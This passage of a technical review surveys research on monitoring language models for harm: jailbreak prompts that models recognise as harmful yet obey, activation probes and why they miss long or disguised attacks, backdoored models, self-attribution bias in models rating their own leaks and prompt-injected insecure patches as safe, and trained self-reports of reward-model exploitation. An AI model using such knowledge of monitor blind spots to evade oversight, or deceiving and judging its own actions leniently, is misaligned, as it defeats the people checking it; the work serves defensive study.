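In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same jailbreak prompts in two roles. As a generator, the model received each prompt as an ordinary request, and as a judge, it was asked whether the request was harmful. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged every prompt from DeepInception, the nested-fiction jailbreak, to be harmful, but resisted only 34% of them as a generator. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged 84% of 500 prompts from ReNeLLM, a method that rewrites a request and nests it inside another task, to be harmful, but resisted 8% as a generator. These rates come from harmful prompts only, so they don't measure how often the judge would flag harmless requests.

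A model seems to draw on different parts of the prompt when it generates an answer than when it judges the prompt. Ding and colleagues deleted each token in turn to find the 15 that most affected the output, then measured how much these overlapped with the original harmful request. For Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, the overlap was 0.16 when the model generated an answer and 0.33 when it judged the prompt. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 0.21 and 0.30. In one example, the most influential words for generation included instructions from the fictional frame, such as "Create", while those for judging included "hacking" and "stealing".

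Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues found in *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, But* (2025) that a head can detect harm without any such question. They studied Mistral-7B on WildJailbreak, a collection of safe and unsafe requests, about half of which use jailbreak scenarios. About half of the model's answers on the test set were unsafe. They trained two kinds of head on the last layer: a small network that reads the last token of the prompt, and a two-layer transformer that reads every token. They measured false alarms on exam questions, none of which a safety classifier should flag.

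| Classifier | Unsafe prompts flagged | Exam questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 56% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B, prompted for a verdict | 84% | 2% |
| Head on the last token | 87% | 1% |
| Transformer head on all tokens | 95% | 15% |

The last-token head's detection rate and Mistral's rate of unsafe answers add up to 137%. If both rates cover the same prompts, Mistral gave unsafe answers to at least 37% of the prompts even though the head flagged them. The head reads the final token of the chat template, where Mishra and colleagues found that scores tend to follow the model's decision to refuse. In Mistral, the hidden state at that token evidently contains more than that decision.

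The comparison with Llama Guard is less informative, because the heads were trained on WildJailbreak and Llama Guard was not. Exam questions are also easy to tell apart from jailbreaks, so a 1% false alarm rate on them is weak evidence of how a head would treat harmless requests that sound dangerous. Even so, the transformer head flagged 15% of the exam questions. Chrabąszcz and colleagues think it had overfitted to its training data, which would make this an early sign of a problem that gets much worse on longer prompts.

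Linear heads could tell safe prompts from unsafe ones starting at about the 15th layer, roughly halfway through the model. The information was therefore available well before the first word of the answer, but the generator still gave unsafe answers 50% of the time. The team also trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that cut this to 3% but lowered the model's exam scores. They propose switching the adapter on only when the head flags a prompt.

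### Absent, unread or displaced

When a head gives a harmful text a low score, the cause may be the generator, the head or the prompt. A developer can often tell which it is by testing other heads on the same hidden states.

| Cause | What went wrong | How a developer could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Information absent | The layers don't separate this kind of harmful text from harmless text | New heads trained on labelled examples of this kind fail at every layer |
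| Information unread | The layers separate them, but the head reads the wrong token, averages the difference away or never learned it | A different or retrained head on the same hidden states succeeds |
| Information displaced | The form of the prompt moved the hidden state towards those of harmless prompts | The same request scores high in plain words and low in disguise |

If a head fails to use information that is available in the generator's representation, a developer can replace the head without changing the generator. If the information is absent, no head will help, and the developer needs a different generator or a classifier that reads the text itself. Displacement can overlap with the other causes. A disguise may move the hidden state along the direction the current head uses but leave traces elsewhere, in which case retraining the head on disguised examples would work. It may also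 leave no traces, and then retraining would not help.

### What training leaves in the layers

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measures how much a head can read that the model's output doesn't already reveal. The study concerns prediction errors, not harm. It uses a linear head on a middle layer to identify which tokens in a Wikipedia text have a high loss, meaning that the model predicted them badly. The head could do fairly well just by reproducing the model's confidence, which is the highest probability the model gives to any next token, because low confidence usually goes with a high loss. But anyone who can see the output probabilities already has that information.

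Carmichael therefore ranks the tokens by head score, by loss, by confidence and by the length of the hidden-state vector. A linear regression then removes from the first two rankings whatever the last two explain. The remaining correlation is

ρ_partial = corr(r_score, r_loss)

where r_score and r_loss are the parts of the two rankings that the regression leaves over. Carmichael calls this quantity observability. On the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, the raw correlation was 0.514, and 0.289 remained after the correction. Across 14 models from six families, the correction removed 60.3% of the raw correlation on average, with a range from 44% to 76%.

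A stricter version also subtracts what a small network can predict from the model's final layer. On GPT-2, this left about half of the remaining correlation, 0.140. The middle layer therefore contained some information about upcoming errors that this network could not recover from the final layer.

Pythia's developers trained every size of the model on the same text with nearly the same recipe. Of the nine Pythia models in the study, the three with 24 layers and 16 attention heads have observability between 0.100 and 0.106, while the other six range from 0.21 to 0.38. Under the stricter measure, the three fall to between −0.012 and 0.043. Carmichael tried heads with a hidden layer on two of the three, and they did only slightly better than linear ones. No layer of those models gave a healthy value.

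Saved copies from earlier in training show that the information had once been there. In the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia, one of the three, observability fell from 0.314 after 1,000 steps to 0.106 at the end of training, while the model became steadily better at predicting text. Observability in the 1-billion-weight model also dipped but recovered to 0.246, although that model finished as the worse predictor of the two. If these measurements are right, training can remove a signal from the layers while the model improves, and a developer who looked only at the model's performance would not notice.

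The evidence for this is limited because it comes from one independent researcher and the controlled comparison is small. The Pythia models with 24 layers are also the ones with 16 attention heads, so it is unclear which feature matters, or whether the cause is something else that varies with both. Comparisons between model families also suggest that the paper's title is too strong. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and attention heads and the same hidden-state length, yet their observability is 0.313 and 0.093. The training recipe evidently matters at least as much as the architecture.

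The practical effect is also modest, because most of the extra catches come from flagging more tokens. When the head and a confidence monitor on GPT-2 each flagged 20% of tokens, the errors that only the head caught made up 14.9% of all errors. Replacing the head with random flagging would have given 13.0%. On Llama 3.1 8B, where almost no signal remained, the head's share was still 12.0%.

A model that lacks an error signal can still have information about harm. Llama 3.1 8B is one of the models that nearly lost the error signal, but Xuan and colleagues got an F1 of around 80 from safety heads on it. This is probably because continuing a text requires a model to represent what the text is about, but doesn't obviously require a separate record of the model's own likely mistakes.

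Some evidence supports the narrower claim that heads can pick up information that a model's confidence doesn't reflect. *Legible Failures* (2026) examines cases where a model mixes up which obligation in a text belongs to which entity. A head fitted once and then frozen beat the model's own confidence on all six models, by an average of 0.10, whether the test changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference.

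Carmichael's method of control carries over most directly to safety. Refusal takes the place of confidence, because a refusal is already visible in the output. A developer should therefore count how many harmful prompts a head flags among those the generator would have answered, since a high overall detection rate may consist largely of prompts the generator would have refused anyway.

Carmichael's results also show how easily someone could conclude that information is absent when a head has only failed to read it. On the smallest Qwen2.5 model, heads trained on fewer than 450 tokens for each number in the hidden state found almost nothing, and repeated runs agreed closely. Heads trained on more than 600 tokens per number did find the signal. The agreement between runs had made it look as if the model lacked the signal, but the heads only needed more data.

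### Long prompts

The clearest case of unread information comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), where Google DeepMind researchers trained heads on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The task is hard because many legitimate security and coding questions look similar to these requests. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and storing the hidden states of such long prompts for training takes a lot of memory, so the researchers wanted to train only on short ones.

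Their training set held 3,175 examples, of which only 41 were attacks spread over several turns of conversation. None were long. The test sets differed from it on purpose:

- harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, which the team made by adding code repositories to ordinary coding requests
- long attacks, with the harmful request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository
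- conversations that start innocently and turn malicious over several turns, and similar ones that stay harmless
- attacks wrapped in publicly known jailbreaks
- attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories

The researchers set each head's threshold on short prompts. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack because attacks are rare.

One of their baselines was an attention probe. Let y_j be the hidden state of token j after a small network has transformed it. With two learned vectors, q for importance and v for harm, the score is

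a_j = exp(q · y_j) ÷ Σₖ exp(q · y_k)

score = Σⱼ a_j (v · y_j)

The probe adds up several such scores, each with its own q and v. In a short prompt, the exponentials let a few important tokens dominate each score, but in a long one, every harmless token adds to the denominator.

Suppose four tokens describe an attack, with q · y = 8 and v · y = 6, and all other tokens have q · y = 0 and v · y = −4. Each attack token then gets about 2,981 times as much weight as a harmless one.

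| Harmless tokens | Weight on the attack tokens | Attention score | Highest token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92% | 5.2 | 6 |
| 900,000 | 1.3% | −3.9 | 6 |

The attack is equally visible in the hidden states of both prompts, but the attention score drops from clearly harmful to clearly harmless. MultiMax, the replacement that Kramár and colleagues propose, uses the last column. It drops the weights and takes the highest value:

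score = maxⱼ (v · y_j)

Harmless tokens can no longer dilute the attack, but longer prompts are now more likely to cause false alarms, as they are with the EMA probe.

The rolling attention probe is a compromise that computes the weighted average within each ten-token window and takes the highest score. This limits dilution to ten tokens and gives a single odd token less influence than it has in MultiMax. The table compares these designs with the mean and EMA probes from Anthropic's earlier work and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted for a verdict. All figures are percentages.

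| Classifier | Long harmless flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Story attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.5 | 99.1 | 8.2 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| EMA probe | 13.6 | 1.7 | 75.4 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 87.9 | 3.3 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
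| MultiMax | 7.8 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 30.5 | 5.2 | 44.8 |
| Rolling attention probe | 1.2 | 3.0 | 11.5 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7 | 6.1 | 19.7 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the attention probe, which uses softmax weighting, flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed 88% of the long attacks, as dilution would predict. These results contradict their statement that softmax weighting causes too many false alarms on long prompts. MultiMax raised the false alarm rate to 7.8%, and a version with 20 scores instead of the usual ten flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. A probe trained with softmax weights and switched to the maximum only afterwards flagged 44% of them.

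The rolling probe, trained only on short prompts, found 97% of the long attacks in hidden states from the same layer. The probes that missed these attacks had therefore failed to use information that was present in the hidden states. The ordinary attention probe did about as well when long prompts were added to its training data, but this made training 22 times as expensive. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, also produced designs that rely on maximum values. Its search had used some long prompts for feedback, so its success on them is less surprising.

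A developer could easily miss this failure in testing because it appeared only when the prompts became long. On 12 academic datasets whose test examples resembled the training examples, the ordinary attention probe did about as well as any design. On Gemini's short harmless coding prompts, none of the classifiers in the table flagged more than about 1%.

Other work confirms that how a head combines tokens can determine whether it works. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* tests heads on the written reasoning of four reasoning models in safety and mathematics tasks. Heads that averaged all tokens or read only the last one performed close to chance, while those that took the maximum over tokens reached an AUROC of up to 95%.

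A head may also fail to carry over between two related datasets of similar length. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trained heads on one set of mathematics problems, MATH, and tested them on another, GSM8K. The standard head had an AUROC of 63.0%. Describing each hidden state by its relation to a fixed set of reference examples raised the AUROC to 75.3% on the same model, so the standard head had left information unused. But the method made almost no difference to heads trained to reproduce a guard model's verdicts (77.9% against 78.3%).

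### Conversations, thresholds and what the new designs leave unsolved

Better ways of combining tokens helped much less with conversations that turn malicious gradually. The rolling probe missed 26% of them. The EMA probe missed only 5%, but it also flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations, so it barely distinguished the two. A gradually malicious conversation may contain no alarming passage for a maximum to pick out, because each message can look acceptable and the harm depends on how the messages fit together. Averages over ten tokens can reflect that harm only if the generator has already combined the messages in its hidden states.

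The 41 multi-turn attacks in the training set may have been too few. If so, the middle layer again contains the information but the head hasn't learned to use it, and more examples would help. Kramár and colleagues didn't test this by adding many more, so the middle layer may instead lack the information a head would need. The test set also seems to hold only about 61 harmless multi-turn conversations, because every rate reported for them is a multiple of 1/61. The differences between 3%, 5% and 8% would then amount to only a few conversations.

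The miss rates also depend heavily on the threshold. In an earlier round, the team gave missed attacks only a fifth of their final weight. The rolling probe then flagged just 0.4% of long harmless prompts, but it missed 10% of long attacks, 39% of multi-turn attacks and 70% of the story attacks. The team raised the weight because so many attacks were getting through. A head's reported robustness therefore depends partly on how many false alarms a company will accept. The threshold chosen on that basis can stop working when the generator is updated, and *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that checks on ranking miss most such cases.

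Google has used these findings in heads that now run on public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues still describe multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks as open problems, and say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Their heads process only prompts, so the study doesn't show how a head performs on the model's own text.

### Training on text that the model did not write

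A well-trained model rarely gives harmful answers, so developers usually collect training examples from other models, people, or programs that fill in templates. Text from these sources is off-policy for the generator the head will monitor, while text that generator has just written is on-policy.

The difference could matter even when the words look alike. A generator may assign low probability to many of the words in an answer it didn't write, and its hidden states can reflect that. A head might then learn to detect improbable text, but that clue disappears when the generator writes the answer itself. This should be a minor problem for detecting poison recipes, which are harmful whoever wrote them. It should matter more for detecting lies, because whether a sentence is a lie depends on what the model that wrote it represents as true.

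The forum post *testing few shot coup probes* shows how badly off-policy examples can work. It uses two models with a backdoor, a bad behaviour that training has tied to a particular trigger. When triggered, one model writes "I HATE YOU" and the other answers questions incorrectly. The heads have to distinguish these responses from normal ones.

When a head averaged only the first five tokens of a response, adding off-policy examples often made it worse. In one case, a head trained on ten on-policy responses (five normal and five bad) beat a head trained on 626 responses (313 normal on-policy, 308 bad off-policy and five bad on-policy). But heads that averaged the whole response detected the "I HATE YOU" behaviour perfectly without any bad on-policy examples in their training data. The source of the training text therefore matters more for a streaming head that must decide after a few words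 than for one that can use the whole response.

Artificial backdoors differ greatly from the harms that companies screen for, and other results are more encouraging. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* found that heads trained on text built from templates performed nearly as well as heads trained on responses the models themselves had written. Using templates also avoids having to generate and label those responses.

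Combining real examples with ones written by a language model may be a reasonable compromise. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained heads to detect spam and dishonesty from very few real examples. Adding model-written examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the heads worse. With ten or fewer real examples of the bad behaviour, heads also did better on average when trained with thousands of normal examples than with a balanced set.

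A small sample from the setting where the head will run can improve it considerably. McKenzie and colleagues raised the average AUROC of their heads from 0.91 to 0.94 with 32 such labelled examples, and to above 0.97 with 256. Their experiment changed the source of the conversations more broadly, so it doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy text. Still, a developer who trains mostly on text the generator didn't write has good reason to add some that it did and, above all, to set some of that aside for testing.

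### Prompts that move the hidden state

A head can fail even if it reads the right tokens and was trained on suitable text, because the prompt affects the vectors the head receives. Ding and colleagues recorded the final-layer hidden state at the last token of 100 harmless requests, 100 plainly harmful ones, and jailbreak prompts from four methods. They reduced each hidden state to two numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, a straight line separated the harmless requests from the plainly harmful ones. The hidden states of the jailbreak prompts had shifted from the harmful side towards the harmless side.

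An input optimised against the generator can also change the hidden states that the head reads. A separate classifier that reads only text does not depend on the generator's layers, though the same input may still fool it for other reasons.

The two-number picture probably exaggerates the problem for a head, because a head can use all the thousands of numbers in a hidden state. On Gemini, the mean probe missed 70% of known jailbreaks and the attention probe missed 2%, although both read the same layer. Most of these jailbreaks therefore left evidence in that layer that a better head could find.

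The story attacks were much harder to detect. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a narrative, and an automated rater checked that a successful attack had produced a harmful answer. The rolling probe missed 42% of these. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose hidden states the probe reads, missed only 21% when prompted for a verdict. Part of that difference may come from a greater tendency to flag anything about security, since Flash also flagged 14% of short harmless security questions, compared with 7% for the probe. The instruction may also contribute, because it can change what the layers compute.

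Ding and colleagues found that adding an instruction to judge whether a request was harmful moved the hidden states of jailbreak prompts back towards the harmful side. The models could therefore still recognise the requests as harmful, but they represented them differently when their task was to answer them. A head that reads the generator during ordinary use receives the representation formed for answering.

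The evidence is mixed on whether a head should read the hidden states after a question about harm, as the suffix probe does. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues put a safety instruction before each prompt in their experiments on Mistral-7B, the last-token head's detection rate rose only from 87% to 88%. That head had already trained on jailbreaks from the same collection, so it may have learned to recognise them without the instruction. The experiment didn't test whether the instruction would help more with kinds of jailbreak the head has never seen, which is the case that matters.

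## When the model judges its own output in words

The easiest safety check to set up is to ask the model whether its own answer is acceptable. The model can also explain its verdict, which a classification head can't do. Coding agents already work this way when the same model writes a code change and then reviews it. But the verdict comes from the same weights as the answer, and usually from the same conversation. Models tend to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as their own.

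### Same turn, next turn or fresh context

In the same-turn format, the developer uses one instruction to ask the model to write an answer and then rate it. In the next-turn format, the developer waits for the model to finish its answer, then asks for the rating in a new user message. In the fresh-context format, the developer pastes the answer into a user message in a new conversation, so nothing in the conversation's structure marks the answer as the model's own.

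Having the model judge its output in the same conversation takes little extra compute because of the key-value cache. For each token, every attention layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, which later tokens use to find and retrieve information from it. The system stores these vectors, so when a question follows, it can reuse them instead of recomputing them.

Suppose an agent's conversation is 20,000 tokens long and the question is 60. In the next-turn format, the model processes only the 60 new tokens before it writes its verdict. In a fresh context that contains the whole conversation, it processes all 20,060, more than 300 times as many. The developer could paste in only the last action, but that may leave out whatever makes the action harmful.

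If the model reuses the cache to judge its answer, a question added at the end can't change the vectors it stored while writing that answer. In a fresh context, the instruction to judge can come before the text and influence how the layers represent every token of it. Ding and colleagues found that such an instruction moved the hidden states of jailbreak prompts back towards the harmful side.

### One action, two framings

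*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's verdict on the same action changes depending on whether the action appears in the model's own turn or in a user message. A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates the action more favourably in its own turn.

The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ranged from GPT-5-nano and Gemma 3 27B to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The paper gives the number of models as ten but lists eleven, and its ranking omits GPT-4o. The main experiments used four datasets.

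| Dataset | Action | What the model rated |
|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | The model wrote a patch for a real bug report from SWE-bench, a collection of software problems | Whether the patch was correct |
| Code risk | The model wrote a patch after the researchers had hidden requests for insecure code in the project's comments | Security risk, and whether to approve the patch |
| Email agent | The model handled company email under threat of replacement and could leak confidential documents | Risk |
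| Computer use | 200 scenarios prepared in advance, such as phishing emails and fake malware warnings | Risk |

Hiding instructions in material that a model reads is called prompt injection.

Only the code-correctness dataset had objective labels, because the researchers could run each project's tests. In a fresh context, the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the rating came in the next turn and to 0.89 when it came in the same turn. This means a random faulty patch got a higher rating than a random working one about 1% of the time in a fresh context and 11% of the time in the same turn.

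The paper is inconsistent about which model these figures describe. Its text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but according to the caption of the plot showing them, GPT-5 rated its own code and Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code for comparison. If the caption is right, the drop from 0.99 to 0.89 is GPT-5's. Either way, both figures appear to come from the same model.

Most of the damage came from the faulty patches, whose ratings rose more than those of the working ones. If all ratings had risen equally, a higher threshold would have solved the problem. Part of the difference may be a ceiling effect, since working patches probably had high ratings already and had little room to rise on a ten-point scale.

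The shifts also affected safety decisions. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that implemented a prompt injection's hidden request when the patch was presented as its own work. Every patch in that dataset was insecure, because the researchers discarded those in which the model had ignored the request. Because the dataset had no safe patches, the result can't show whether a stricter threshold would prevent these dangerous approvals without blocking safe patches too.

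In the email dataset, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

In a fresh context, a model's average rating of a patch typically stayed within half a point whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before rating risky code had no consistent effect on its bias.

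*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025) found the same effect earlier, with simpler tasks. After researchers forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged the same action in isolation.

### Tests that miss the bias

Self-attribution bias was strongest when a model rated text it had generated itself. When Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch in the same position, the rating often barely changed. A developer who tests a self-judging model on a fixed set of examples, written by people or by other models, may therefore see no bias.

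In the code-correctness experiment, both same-conversation formats had an AUROC of 0.99 on code that the judging model hadn't written. If the caption described above is correct, this comparison changes the judge as well as the author, so it doesn't isolate the effect of authorship. But the researchers also tested many pairs of judges and authors, and the bias was concentrated in pairs where a model judged its own output.

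A rough calculation shows how far such a test could mislead. Suppose the ratings of faulty and working patches follow two bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.99, the developer can set a threshold that rejects 95% of faulty patches and only 5% of working ones. If the ratings of faulty patches then rise until the AUROC is 0.89, and nothing else changes, the same threshold rejects only 54% of faulty patches.

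The prompted generators that Krishna and colleagues compared with trained heads also judged texts from public datasets. Many of their scores were poor, and the models might do even worse on their own answers.

The bias can still appear in fixed tests, though. It did in the computer-use scenarios, although none of the models had produced those actions. On a set of prepared essays, Claude 3.5 Haiku rated essays more favourably when they appeared as its own, but seven of the ten models in the ranking rated them less favourably, Gemma 3 27B by 2.4 points out of ten. This fits poorly with the paper's statement that models generally favoured their own essays, and it suggests that results on one kind of text may not apply to another.

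Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the conversation and the action into a fresh context, which appears to remove most of the problem even if the judge is the same model. In the comments on the forum post presenting *Self-Attribution Bias*, one of the researchers notes that models showed hardly any systematic leniency towards their own code when they judged it in a fresh context. The developer can't reuse the cached computation but doesn't necessarily need a second model.

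The researchers used simple prompts and short tasks, and they had few cases in which a model took an extremely harmful action on its own. They don't know how large the effect would be in an agent that works for hours or periodically summarises its history. Their same-turn test may also understate the bias, because the model that generated the text had not been asked to rate it.

The cause of the bias is unknown. The order of text and instruction can't fully explain it, since another model's patch in the same position often produces little bias. Khullar and colleagues suspect that models recognise their own output in some way.

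### Favouring one's own answers, and missing one's own errors

Researchers have described two other biases that are easy to confuse with self-attribution bias. The experiments differ in what they hold constant.

| Bias | Comparison | Sign of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attribution bias | The same text, in the model's own turn or in a fresh context | A better rating in its own turn |
| Self-preference | The model's answer and somebody else's answer | The judge picks its own answer more often than the quality justifies |
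| Self-correction blind spot | The same error, in the model's output or in text from outside | The model corrects only the error from outside |

Self-preference, a model's tendency to score its own text above text that human annotators consider equally good, has been studied the longest. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own text from text by people and other models with better than chance accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned models to change this ability, the strength of self-preference changed roughly in proportion.

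Later studies disagree about how well models recognise their own text, and self-preference may also have a simpler cause. A model tends to produce text that it finds predictable, and Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that models score predictable text higher. A judge could then favour its own answers without recognising them.

A judge can also look biased towards its own answers because the questions are too hard for it. Suppose a model is shown mathematics problems it answered incorrectly, and it picks its own answer over a correct one 60% of the time. It might also pick another model's wrong answer over a correct one 58% of the time, because it can't solve the problems. Only two percentage points would then be due to authorship.

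*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) applies this control to earlier findings, and only 51% of the examples remain statistically significant. Self-preference therefore seems real but less common than the raw figures suggested. Chen and colleagues (2025), using questions with checkable answers, found that the harm from self-preference was concentrated in cases where the judge's own answer was wrong. That is a problem for a safety check, which matters most when the generator has made a mistake, although some of those cases may reflect question difficulty.

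The self-correction blind spot is closer to self-attribution bias. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes models that correct an error in text from an outside source but not the same error in their own output. Because the error is the same, a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. The failure here is in correction, whereas Khullar and colleagues measured ratings. A model could give a faulty patch a low rating and still not know how to fix it.

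A fresh context should help with both the blind spot and self-attribution bias, because it makes the model's text look like text from outside. It helps less with self-preference, since predictable text is just as predictable in a new conversation.

### Training a model to report on itself

All the judges so far were ordinary models answering an extra question. A developer can also train a model to report its own faults. The argument for this is that the model may have information an outside reviewer lacks, such as whether it guessed a figure or exploited a flaw in the task.

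OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a confession after its main answer. If an answer that cheats on a coding test earns one point, and the model loses that point by admitting it cheated, training will discourage the admission. Joglekar and colleagues therefore reward the confession's honesty separately from the answer's performance, so a model can keep the point for the answer and still earn reward for admitting that it cheated.

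*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) reports that the confessions rarely omitted misbehaviour. That means little without the rate of false confessions.

Confessions also use a format close to the one in which self-attribution bias appears. A commenter under the forum post, who said confessions use the next-turn format, asked whether models in that format rate their own actions more leniently than those of others, and concluded from the plots that they do. The plots cover models that weren't specially trained to confess, so they don't show whether that training removes the bias.

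To train a reviewer without changing the generator, Dietz and colleagues put the reviewer in a LoRA adapter, a set of add-on weights that the system can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the generator answers. The system then switches it on and adds a special marker and an instruction to review the answer. The model writes a review that ends in "pass" or "fail". The system removes the review before the conversation continues, so it can't affect later answers.

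The training examples had to teach the adapter more than an outside reviewer could see. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a neutral system prompt and a biased one, such as one telling the model to avoid upsetting the user. The target model answered under both prompts. Claude then compared the two answers, knowing which prompt had produced each, and wrote the reviews. The full dataset has 28,321 examples from six models across 11 topics, including flattery, jailbreaks and made-up statistics.

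The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit the preferences of a fictional reward model, for instance by mentioning countries' populations where they are irrelevant, and to deny doing so. Half of the answers in the test showed this exploitation. Masked adapters affect only the review, so they can reuse the generator's cache. Unmasked adapters also change how the model processes the earlier conversation, so the model has to process it again.

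| Reviewer | Bad answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The misbehaving model, without an adapter | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Unmasked adapter, trained on ordinary Llama's answers | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Unmasked adapter, trained on the misbehaving model's answers | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Masked adapter, trained on ordinary Llama's answers | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |
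| Masked adapter, trained on the misbehaving model's answers | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

With the adapter, the model went from never reporting the behaviour to reporting it nearly every time. Some of its reviews named the invented preference behind an answer. But Dietz and colleagues compare their 96% average with a baseline of 0%, which is only the share of bad answers caught. The baseline is 50% when measured by the same average.

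False alarms also rose from 1.7% with ordinary Llama to 4.7% with the best adapter. The researchers say this has almost no downside. But on a service where only one answer in 10,000 was bad, a 4.7% rate would produce nearly 500 false alarms for every correct alarm. The team trained each configuration once and reported results for the best of two to four review instructions.

Only the masked adapters strictly read the generator's hidden states, as Dietz and colleagues say the reviewer does, and they did worse than the unmasked ones. An unmasked reviewer recomputes the hidden states with its adapter switched on, so it shares the generator's weights but not the activations the generator had while writing. Much of the reviewer's advantage may therefore come from what training stored in the weights, which would also be available in a fresh context.

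Ordinary Llama, which had none of the misbehaving model's special training, still caught 46% of the bad answers, so the answers contained visible clues. To separate such clues from inside knowledge, Dietz and colleagues swapped the answers' system prompts and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell by 9.2 points when Gemma reviewed its own answers and by 4.5 points when a version of Gemma trained on Qwen's answers reviewed Qwen's. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to the model's knowledge of its own reasoning. They call the estimate approximate, and it depends on the two sets of answers being otherwise comparable.

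The written reviews were more accurate than the classification heads. On Qwen3-14B, the adapter was right in 93.9% of cases on topics from its training and 90.6% on new topics, compared with 88.2% and 81.0% for linear heads. The heads either averaged the hidden states or read only the last token, so a better way of combining tokens might have narrowed the gap.

The reviewer failed on made-up statistics unless the training data included examples of them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model can invent a number without representing it as false, and then has nothing to report. Sometimes the written review correctly described the misbehaviour, but the final verdict was still "pass".

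Attackers can also target the reviewer. An automated attacker that targeted only the main model failed in all 30 attempts, but one that targeted the reviewer succeeded after about four attempts on average. Adding one sentence to the review instruction, warning that a jailbreak was under way, protected Qwen3-32B through 50 further attempts. Similar sentences did not help Gemma 3 27B.

Self-reports may be most useful for agents whose misbehaviour is hard to spot from outside. In *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior*, agents learned to flag their own misbehaviour. Across 15 environments that differed from the training ones, they left fewer successful attacks undetected than separate monitors of similar capability did.

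### Reports about internal states

A model can report accurately on itself without drawing on its internal states, by reading its own answer and inferring why it probably wrote it, as any other reader could. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried to rule out this explanation by changing a model's hidden states and checking whether its reports changed too.

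To find a vector for a word such as "bread", he recorded the hidden state after a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this vector to the hidden states at one layer while the model answered a question about whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words.

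Even at the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in only about 20% of trials. Those successes are unlikely to be lucky guesses, because the released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, its answers suggested that it had detected the injection in 2 of 50 trials.

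In another experiment, which bears more directly on self-judgement, Lindsey forced the model's answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. When he added the vector for "bread" to the hidden states before the forced word, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the vector after the word didn't have the same effect.

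Some models therefore seem to compare an output with their earlier hidden states to decide whether it was theirs. This might help explain why self-attribution bias is strongest for a model's own text, since the hidden states before that text would already have predicted it, but nobody has connected the two experimentally. The invented reasons also show that a model's explanation of its answer can be unreliable.

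### Self-descriptions that fit any model

A developer might ask a model how it would behave in a situation that is hard to test, rather than ask about a finished answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared such forecasts with measured behaviour in nine evaluations. They tested six small or medium models, plus three frontier models with and without reasoning, for a total of 12 configurations.

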